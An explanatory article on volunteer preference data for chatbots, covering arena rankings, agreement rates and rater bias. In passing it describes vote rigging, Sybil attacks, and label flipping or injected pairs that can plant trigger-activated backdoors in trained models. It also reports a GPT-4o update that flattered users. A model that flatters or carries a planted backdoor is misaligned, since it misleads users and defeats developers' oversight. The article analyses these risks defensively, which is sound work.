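# Quality, manipulation and poisoning in preference data contributed by volunteers

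## How volunteer preference data are collected and what they are used for

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Chatbot developers add up these judgments to rank competing models. They also train models on the judgments so that the models produce more of what people chose. The approach suits open-ended requests, such as a cover letter or an explanation of inflation, where no answer key exists but most readers can tell which of two answers they prefer.

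Contractors and crowdworkers, paid by the task or by the hour, supply much of this material. This is called paid labelling. Volunteer data come from unpaid people who choose to contribute to an open site or project. The two best-known sources are OpenAssistant, a project of the non-profit LAION that published its conversations in 2023, and Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April of that year. Chatbot Arena later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. Other sites have copied the format, and "arena" is now the general word for a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one.

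Volunteer preference data are appealing partly because of their cost. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), a post by the research group that started the site, cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model. Outside researchers could not obtain that dataset.

### One comparison in three settings

In OpenAssistant, a comparison began when a volunteer typed a prompt into a web page. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) explains that so many people liked this task that the project ran a lottery to decide which prompts went forward. Several other volunteers then labelled the prompt, and the software dropped it if their labels marked it as spam or unsuitable. Otherwise it became the root of a "conversation tree", from which replies and follow-up questions branched. Volunteers wrote most of the replies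 themselves, playing the assistant and often looking things up first. Other volunteers labelled the replies, and others ranked two or more replies to the same prompt by preference. When rankings conflicted, the project merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds a single ranking from pairwise majorities. A ranking of three replies contains three comparisons: first over second, first over third and second over third.

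More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks in return for points on a public scoreboard, and volunteer moderators watched for abuse. The dataset holds 161,443 messages, 8,576 of them synthetic, in 35 languages. Its 461,292 ratings score individual messages for qualities such as creativity, helpfulness and rudeness, rather than comparing one message with another. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that was still waiting to be selected by lottery. Only 10,968 are complete, meaning that volunteers had supplied the full number of messages and moderation had finished.

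Arena requires much less of each person. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can pick either answer, declare a tie, reject both, keep chatting until they can choose a winner, or leave without voting. The site reveals the names after a vote. Votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site gives visitors no marking scheme. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise voting because they thought a large crowd was unlikely to follow one grading standard.

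The resulting record contains only the conversation, the identities of the two models and one of four outcomes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyses 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025. The left-hand answer won 34% of the time and the right-hand answer 35%, while 17% were ties and in 15% the voter rejected both. Each prompt received exactly one vote, so there is no second opinion on any of these pairs.

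Successive votes by the same visitor are not fully independent. After voting, a visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, and the site gives both the winning answer as context. In the data LMArena (2025) released that July, about 70% of votes were the first of a session, and the longest session ran to 118 votes.

Some votes now come from users who did not set out to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons since March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes since May. The company found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. It added terms to its ranking formula to account for both effects.

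By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard included 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

In a paid project, the developer decides who judges, what they judge and what "better" means. It writes or commissions the prompts, samples two or more answers to each, and gives them to workers with written instructions. It can also send the same pair of answers to several people. *mR3* (2025) counts about 40,000 pairs in 13 languages in HelpSteer3, an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that professional annotators wrote out their reasons for each pair. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the dataset's labels as majority votes, whereas the labels in some other human-labelled sets record a single person's choice.

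The number of conversations per person also differs greatly between paid and volunteer projects. Chiang and colleagues report 338,704 conversations from 143 people for HH, a dataset that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, or about 2,400 per person. For Chatbot Arena in January 2024, they report 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or fewer than three per person. A paid project can check thousands of a worker's choices and stop hiring someone who clicks at random, while an arena's operators have only two or three choices by which to judge the average voter.

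Much of the volunteer data is public. LMSYS released 33,000 voted conversations in July 2023 and over 55,000 in May 2024 for a prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle. Later sets contained 100,000 conversations collected from June to August 2024 and 140,000 from April to July 2025. *VisionArena* adds 30,000 voted conversations about images. HelpSteer3 and HH are public datasets from paid annotators. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share, from July 2025, every vote behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names and the outcomes, so that outsiders could recompute the ranking.

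### From votes to a ranking

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score for each competitor. If s_i is the score of model i, then

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Two sides with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as a win for each side. Chiang and colleagues also give more weight to votes on pairs that the site seldom shows, because it deliberately shows some pairs more often than others.

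The fitted scores are small numbers around zero, and the site stretches them into the range familiar from chess ratings, known as Elo points. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. The multiplier of 400 fits scores measured in powers of ten. For the formula above, which uses powers of e, it becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174:

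points_i = 1000 + 174 × s_i

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((points_j − points_i)/400))

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so the choice of 1,000 is arbitrary. In 2025, LMArena fixed the scale by holding one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of their comparisons, and one that leads by 400 points, 91%.

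The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven ahead of second place and 34 ahead of fifteenth. By the formula, the leader should beat the runner-up in 51% of comparisons and the fifteenth model in 55%. Beside each rank, the site publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst place a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty. This range accounts for sampling error but not for votes cast in bad faith.

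Because the formula fits all the scores together, a vote can change the rank of a model that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose models A and B have each been compared with model C 100 times. A won 60 of its comparisons and B won 62, so B ranks first. Then four more people compare B with C, and all four choose C. B has now won 62 of 104 comparisons, slightly less than 60%, so A moves into first place.

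| | A against C | B against C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60–40, A leads C by 70 points | 62–38, B leads C by 85 points | B, A, C |
| After four more votes for C over B | 60–40, A leads C by 70 points | 62–42, B leads C by 68 points | A, B, C |

A now ranks first, although nobody voted on it. The example leaves out direct meetings between A and B to keep the arithmetic short, but the same four votes would still put A ahead if the two had met 100 times and split the results evenly.

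This is reasonable when the votes are honest, since a loss to C is evidence that B is weaker than it looked. But it also lets a dishonest voter change a model's rank by voting in matches that don't include that model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that each model appeared in only about 1% of the site's comparisons when it listed some 190 models, so someone who could influence a model's rank only through its own matches would waste nearly all of their effort. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, connect the weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that scores candidates by how many rivals each voter places below them. Voting scholars have long known that under this rule, supporters of one candidate can help that candidate by misreporting their views of the others.

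### From comparisons to a trained model

Training uses the same formula with answers in the place of models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training error is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

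where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap between scores into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model puts the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. No person judges most of those answers, so a mistake that the reward model has learned passes into the chatbot unchecked.

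Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under a copy of the chatbot frozen before this training. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the chosen answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected answer's. The developer sets β, which controls how far the chatbot drifts from the frozen copy.

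Both losses have the largest gradients on pairs that the model currently gets wrong. If a reward model already scores a good answer 3 higher than a poor one, a label that agrees with it gives a loss of about 0.05 and changes the model very little. Reversing the label (a label flip) raises the loss to about 3.05 and makes the gradient roughly twenty times as large, in the wrong direction. A false label on a clear-cut pair therefore affects the model more than a false label on a close one.

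Volunteer votes reach training by more than one route. LMArena has said it shares a percentage of its data with model providers to help them improve their models. Anyone can download the public datasets, and *mR3* used both the 140,000-vote release and HelpSteer3 for its reward models.

The quality of the votes as training data is harder to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares popular preference datasets used for training. Averaged over seven benchmark scores, Arena's 55,000-vote set reached 62.5 and its 100,000-vote set 61.7, about level with the paid set HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, at 61.7. The preference mix for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 69.4. These datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in who judged them, so the scores are weak evidence about the volunteers themselves. They do suggest that the larger Arena set gained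 nothing from its size.

### Ways the data can be bad, and the harm that follows

Two careful people can choose differently because they want different things. To estimate how much this matters, Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers for each request. The service was predicted to beat the strongest single model in 54% of cases when it used only the prompt, and in 65% when it also used information about the user's tastes. Reducing such honest disagreement to one score discards information about people, because the score describes an average voter who may resemble few of the real ones.

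Apathetic votes, which people cast without reading or caring, are effectively random and add noise. If a fifth of the votes between two models are apathetic, a true lead of 100 points shows up as about 79. With enough votes, the models still rank in the right order, but they look more alike than they are and the ranking takes longer to settle. A reward model trained on such votes learns a similarly weakened preference.

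Vandals want to spoil the data or have fun, and don't care which model wins. How much harm they can do depends on the site. In an arena, a vandal controls a prompt and a vote, and the vote has about the same effect as a careless one. In OpenAssistant, volunteers also wrote the answers, so a vandal could put abuse or nonsense directly into the text a chatbot would learn from.

Coordinated manipulation pushes results in a chosen direction. In an arena, it takes the form of vote rigging, which means casting votes to move a chosen model regardless of the quality of the answers. In a training set, an attacker can flip labels or add pairs made for the purpose (data injection). Either method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the trained model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. One person can also use many accounts to pose as many contributors, which security researchers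 call a Sybil attack. Random errors partly cancel as the data grow, but errors that all point the same way do not, and four of them were enough to skew the result in the three-model example above.

It is seldom possible to tell from a single vote for the worse answer whether the voter had unusual taste, clicked without reading or was working for the winner's developer. Where several people judge the same pair, as in OpenAssistant and HelpSteer3, their agreement helps somewhat to distinguish these cases. Arenas get only one vote per prompt, so their operators have to look for patterns in each voter's choices across prompts, and most voters leave very little pattern to find.

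A wrong ranking misleads the people who rely on it, and Fleisig and colleagues note that it may affect which model people use and a company's publicity, funding and eventually revenue. Once somebody has identified the bad votes, the operators can easily repair the ranking by deleting them and fitting the scores again. The 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard also determine only 427 scores, with around 43,000 votes per model on average, so a few strange votes on an unusual topic have little effect.

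A badly trained model is harder to notice and fix. A reward model or chatbot has millions or billions of adjustable numbers and is trained on the text of every pair, so it can learn a narrow rule from a small group of examples and apply it only to similar text. Its average performance may hardly change. Deleting the false pairs from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The developer has to retrain it, and if the dataset is public, anyone else who trained a model on the earlier version has to do the same.

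## How far volunteers and paid raters agree

A basic check on preference data is to show the same pair of answers to two people and see whether they choose the same one. The share of pairs on which they do is the agreement rate. Two people clicking at random between two answers will still agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

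A kappa of 0 means raters agree only as often as they would by guessing, and 1 means they always agree. On two-way choices, where chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26, 73% gives 0.46 and 81% gives 0.62. Raters can agree and still be wrong, for example when a confidently stated mistake convinces them both. Low agreement limits how useful the data is for building a ranking or training a reward model.

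### Why published figures differ

Published agreement rates run from under 60% to about 90%, and much of the spread comes from how researchers count, above all how they treat ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions. On the first round of each conversation, the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third option and 81% of the time when ties were dropped. Guessing would give 33% agreement with three options and 50% with two, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises from about 0.45 to 0.62 even though the people and the answers are the same.

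Agreement also depends on how closely matched the two models are. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as an automatic judge and found that its agreement with human choices rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs.

Instructions can also change how often raters agree. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, told its annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when giving one overall preference, but 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when judging the two separately.

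Finally, many paid projects discard ratings that don't match. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built the dataset that preceded HelpSteer3. Paid annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. Their agreement was at first 0.465, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team clarified the guidelines, added reviews, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and kept the three closest of up to five ratings, which raised kappa to 0.706. It then dropped about a tenth of the samples because their ratings were still too far apart, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, the team discarded about half of all the ratings. Better guidelines probably account for some of the improvement, but selecting ratings because they agree also raises agreement automatically.

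### Paid raters

The figures usually quoted for paid labelling are now several years old. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had OpenAI's labellers choose between summaries. The labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other 73% of the time on the same kind of summaries. Given the margins of error (2 and 4 points), the labellers agreed with the researchers, who had designed the task, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Taking the most common choice of three labellers, which isn't possible in an arena with one vote per prompt, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on part of the training data.

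Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report similar rates for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not screened with a test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening didn't visibly make people more consistent, but the test was mainly about spotting harmful content, so this is not strong evidence against screening.

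Agreement was lower at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared their own choices with those of crowdworkers on about 320 pairs and found agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. They had selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than their judgments, and they suspected that the sample was unusually hard. However, the dataset excluded pairs on which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, where disagreement is most likely.

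Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, agreed nearly 80% of the time when they could choose a tie. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, started with votes from 102 researchers, each given an hour's training. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the pairs, the two experts agreed on 82%. The original experts also judged pairs again after at least two weeks and matched their own earlier choices 94% of the time.

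In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare research ideas written by language models, pairwise agreement on overall quality was 56.8%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.60, much higher than 56.8% agreement would suggest if raters had only two options. The two numbers are compatible if most disagreements were between a win and a tie, since the calculation treated a tie as half a vote for each side.

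The highest published figure is a weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They calculated it after filtering the data much as HelpSteer2 did, and they credit the result partly to that filtering. The figure measures agreement in the finished dataset well, but it gives little indication of how often two of the 6,400 annotators would agree before the outliers were removed.

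### Volunteers

Because each Arena prompt gets only one vote, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them again. These experts did not know which models they were judging and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. Arena's voters agreed with the experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, depending on the expert and the models. The two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama 2 13B, and 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors.

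A 50% baseline makes these figures look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model in both match-ups. Against Llama 2, voters preferred it 81.2% of the time and one expert preferred it 89.4% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people with those leanings but otherwise unrelated choices would agree on about 75% of pairs (0.812 × 0.894, plus 0.188 × 0.106 for the cases where both preferred Llama). The voters and that expert agreed on 72.8%. Over all four pairings of voters with an expert, agreement exceeds this stricter baseline by 5 or 6 points on average, and the experts' agreement with each other exceeds it by about 7. So the check is good evidence that voters recognise a much stronger model, but weak evidence about how well they judge closely matched models like those at the top of the leaderboard.

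In another indirect comparison, by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with Arena's voters 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. It agreed with the recruited experts 85% and 66% of the time. By this measure the volunteers look no noisier than the experts, although the two groups judged different questions and models. GPT-4 may also share some of the voters' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

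OpenAssistant could have produced a direct measure, because several volunteers ranked the same replies. The main text of the project's paper doesn't give one.

| Source and year | Raters compared | Agreement rate | Kappa | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Paid labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54* | Left out |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46* | Left out |
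| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Paid labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45* | Not stated |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | 0.26* | Left out |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23* | Not stated |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Recruited experts | 63% | 0.45 | Counted |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Recruited experts | 81% | 0.62 | Left out |
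| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Arena voters with experts | 72.8–83.1% | 0.46–0.66* | Not stated |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Experts with each other | 79.4%, 89.8% | 0.59, 0.80* | Not stated |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Paid annotators, after filtering | – | 0.89, weighted | No tie option |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Human annotators | nearly 80% | – | Tie was an option |
| *SciArena*, 2025 | Trained experts | 82% | 0.76, weighted | Tie was an option |
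| *Ideation Arena*, 2026 | Experts | 56.8% | 0.60 (alpha) | Half a vote each |

*An asterisk marks a kappa worked out from the agreement rate, assuming two-way choices and 50% chance agreement.*

Of these figures, only the two from Chiang and colleagues compare volunteers and experts on the same battles. The voters' 73–83% and Anthropic's 63% do not show that volunteers are better than crowdworkers, because Anthropic's workers often chose between two answers from the same model, while Arena's voters in this check chose between a strong model and a weaker one.

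### Apathetic and arbitrary votes

Some disagreement comes from people who aren't trying. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much such apathetic votes could affect a ranking. They took Arena's public set of 55,000 votes, assumed that it reflected the true order of its 64 models, replaced a share of the votes with random ones and ranked the models again. They followed three models:

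| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three moved five places. That is surprising, since random votes mainly narrow the gaps between models and leave their order alone. If a share r of the votes is random, a true win rate p becomes

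(1 − r)p + r/2

At r = 10%, a win rate of 64% becomes 62.6%, and a 100-point lead shrinks only to about 90. Large leads shrink proportionally more than small ones, so models that faced different opponents can occasionally swap ranks, but this effect should be minor.

Luck explains the results better. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which a steady effect of apathy would be unlikely to produce. By contrast, when 10% of votes all favoured one model, that model rose in all three of the paper's tests. The dataset contains only about 1,700 votes per model. For a model that wins half its comparisons, randomising a tenth of that many votes will typically move its score around 4 points up or down, enough to shift it several places where scores are close together. With the 43,000 or so votes per model on Arena's leaderboard in November 2026, the typical movement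 would be less than 1 point. The experiment therefore gives more reason for concern about small arenas, new models and narrow categories than about the main ranking.

Nobody knows how many votes are apathetic, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A later paper, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), provides limited evidence on whether the share has changed. It analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. If voters had become less attentive, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have drifted towards 50%. During 2024 it stayed flat at about 66.5%. However, the margin of error is wide enough to hide an increase of roughly 12 percentage points in the share of random votes, and the method cannot detect a constant level of apathy.

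Voters did become more willing to reject both answers. In fourteen pairs of models with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Chen and colleagues also found the increase when they followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. They conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared. For anyone who trains on these data, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2024, though the meaning of a choice between the two answers has changed less.

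Careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues wanted to see how common arbitrary votes, sincere choices between answers when neither is clearly better, might be. They recruited four computer science undergraduates, who had unlimited time and could ask for clarification, to compare models' answers to broad questions such as how to improve the education system. The students judged thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately. Across four pairs of models, their agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06, barely above chance.

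The result comes from only four students and one kind of question, and none of the kappas is for an overall vote like Arena's. SciArena's experts, who judged answers to research questions, agreed far more. Still, the result makes it risky to remove volunteers simply because they disagree with others, since on questions like these the filter would remove conscientious people along with careless ones. Zhao and colleagues also argue that arbitrary votes carry information. An even split between two models on everyday questions is a fair sign that the models are about equally good at them.

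### Length, formatting and flattery

Random errors lower agreement, but shared biases can raise it. If most voters prefer the longer answer, they will agree with each other and the ranking will reward length. Arena's researchers addressed this in an August 2024 post, *Does Style Matter?*, with a method they call style control. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j + γ·z)

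Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Arena estimates γ, the effect of those differences on votes, together with the models' scores. A model that wins partly by writing long answers then gets less credit for those wins. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

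Style control can't separate deserved credit for length from undeserved credit, since an answer may be long because it is thorough. It also doesn't account for factual errors. SciArena reduces the influence of formatting before anyone votes by asking models for plain text and using another model to make the formatting consistent. The SciArena paper also cites a finding from Search Arena, an arena for models that search the web, that people prefer answers with more citations even when the citations don't support the claims.

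Surge AI, which sells paid labelling and so competes with volunteer data, gives the harshest assessment of Arena's voters. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. They blame voters who skim for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

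Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. The treatment of ties makes a large difference. If all 500 votes were choices between two answers, 48% agreement is slightly worse than a coin toss, which is hard to believe given the check by Chiang and colleagues. If the reviewers could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", chance agreement would be only about 29%, based on how often people used each option in the 2024–25 votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed. Surge's result would then be a kappa of about 0.27, close to Anthropic's result with paid crowdworkers. Surge acknowledges that Arena's leaders admit the bias towards length and emojis and say they correct for it, but doubts that any correction can fix such data.

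SciArena's own audit of public votes was much more favorable. Three of its authors reviewed 133 votes on subjects they understood and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% wrong. They had an interest in a good result, just as Surge had in a bad one. They also graded existing votes rather than voting blind themselves, which is an easier test for the votes to pass. People who visit a site about scientific literature probably also know more about its questions than the average Arena visitor.

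Appearances can sway paid raters too. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, although they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful. But a paid project can set rules for its raters, such as HelpSteer3's instruction to favour the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examines the reasons that Nvidia's annotators wrote for their choices and finds that 5.9% mention style and 1.4% mention flattery or agreement with the user. This suggests that the annotators understood the rules. It is weaker evidence that style didn't sway them, because people often don't notice such influences and rarely admit to being flattered.

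In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it praised and agreed with users too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the results of the standard tests and a small user trial looked good.

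These clicks were unpaid feedback but not pairwise preference data. Users rated one answer at a time, with no alternative beside it that might have exposed the flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody can say how much of the problem came from the clicks. Still, users in the trial liked the update, and more votes of the same kind would not have revealed what was wrong with it.

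### OpenAssistant's rankings in training

Another way to judge preference data is to train reward models on them. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this with four datasets, using Llama 3 70B as the base model each time. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The model trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer data scored 79.1%. Those trained on two paid sets, Anthropic's and the original HelpSteer, scored 73.9% and 66.1%. The model trained on HelpSteer2, the heavily filtered paid set that the team was presenting, scored 88.8%.

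OpenAssistant's lead over Anthropic's data comes entirely from the reasoning questions, where the scores were 89.9% and 65.6%. Anthropic's data did slightly better on average in the other three categories. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later warned that RewardBench's mathematics questions format the right and wrong answers differently, so a reward model can pick the right one from the format alone. Overall, the volunteer data seem about as useful as ordinary paid data of their time and clearly worse than paid data with repeated ratings and strict filtering. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the raters may not be the main reason for any of these gaps.

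OpenAssistant's own results with RLHF were mixed. Kilcher and colleagues report scores for two versions of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. One was trained to imitate good replies (supervised training), and the other was trained by RLHF with a reward model built from the volunteers' rankings.

| Benchmark | Supervised training | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| General language tasks (average) | 68.03 | 68.51 |
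| Vicuna chat comparison (Elo points) | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The RLHF version led by 89 points in the chat comparison, which means winning about 63% of the time. It was worse at programming and about the same on the rest. Many users told the project that its RLHF models followed instructions more closely, but InstructGPT had shown larger and more consistent gains.

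Kilcher and colleagues suggest that at least part of the shortfall arose because OpenAssistant's reward model learned from human-written text but had to score machine-written text during RLHF. They do not blame careless volunteers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers written by the model that OpenAI was about to train, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control. Kilcher and colleagues planned to test their explanation by collecting rankings of their own models' answers.

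## Who contributes, and whose preferences are missing

High agreement among raters is less reassuring when the raters are similar. Young programmers may agree about which of two answers is better, but a ranking built on their votes may still mislead people who are older or never write code. How much this matters depends on who contributes and whether the missing people would have chosen differently.

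### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAssistant's volunteers comes from one survey, which the project posted on its contributors' Discord server and 270 people answered. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of them identified as male and that their median age was 26. Their education and familiarity with AI varied much more.

The 270 answers represent about 2% of the project's 13,500 volunteers. The sample wasn't random, so the usual margin of error for a sample of that size, just under 4 percentage points on the share of men, doesn't apply. Kilcher and colleagues point out that the announcement reached only Discord users who were active around that time, and that the keenest contributors were probably the most likely to answer. Spanish speakers who found the site through a video, for example, may never have joined the chat server.

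The bias would have to be very large to change the finding that most volunteers are men. If everyone else was half as likely as men to see and answer the survey, men would still make up about 80% of the volunteers. The median age is less certain, because Discord's users tend to be young.

A volunteer who ranked replies every evening for a month shaped the dataset far more than one who wrote a single prompt. Kilcher and colleagues show in a chart that a few "power users" supplied a large share of the contributions, though they give no percentage in the text. They warn that the data probably over-represent these users' values and interests. For some purposes, however, a sample that favours active people is an advantage.

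The project limited this influence at the ranking stage. Its settings called for three people to rank each set of replies, so the other two could outvote a heavy contributor with unusual tastes. But that contributor could still shape what the others ranked by writing many of the prompts and replies.

English and Spanish dominate the dataset's 35 languages. Together with Russian, French and Italian, they account for over 83% of the messages, and the other 30 languages make up the rest. English was to be expected because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning, including Carlos Santana, whom they thank by name. The make-up of a volunteer dataset can therefore depend heavily on who promotes it.

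### Arena's visitors

Outsiders know even less about the people who vote on Arena. Voters do not give their age, gender, country or occupation in the process described by Chiang and colleagues. They expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, but did not survey them.

The public log that Chen and colleagues analysed includes a scrambled identifier for each voter and facts about the conversation, such as its language and length, but nothing that describes the voter. LMArena tells users that it shares only conversations and votes, never personal information. Its *Privacy Policy* also allows it to collect location data and survey answers, so the company may know things about its voters that outsiders cannot check. Withholding personal information protects voters' privacy, but it also prevents outsiders from testing whether the ranking would hold for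 a different group of voters.

Language is the best available clue to where voters come from, but a rough one, since many people write to chatbots in English although it is not their first language. Up to January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The crowd seems to have become more international soon afterwards, as English prompts account for only about 57% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, most of them from 2024. The two papers may have identified languages differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

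Prompts also give some indication of who contributes. Chiang and colleagues used clustering software to sort them by subject and found 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions. The largest contained only about 1% of the prompts, although several of the topics they list involve programming.

The mix of topics can change a ranking even if everyone has the same tastes. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming a game in Python, but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. Its overall win rate would be 75% if volunteers split their prompts equally between these two topics, but 58% if one prompt in ten asked for a game and the rest asked for film recommendations. With 30 prompts per topic, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap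 between the topics is too large to be due to chance.

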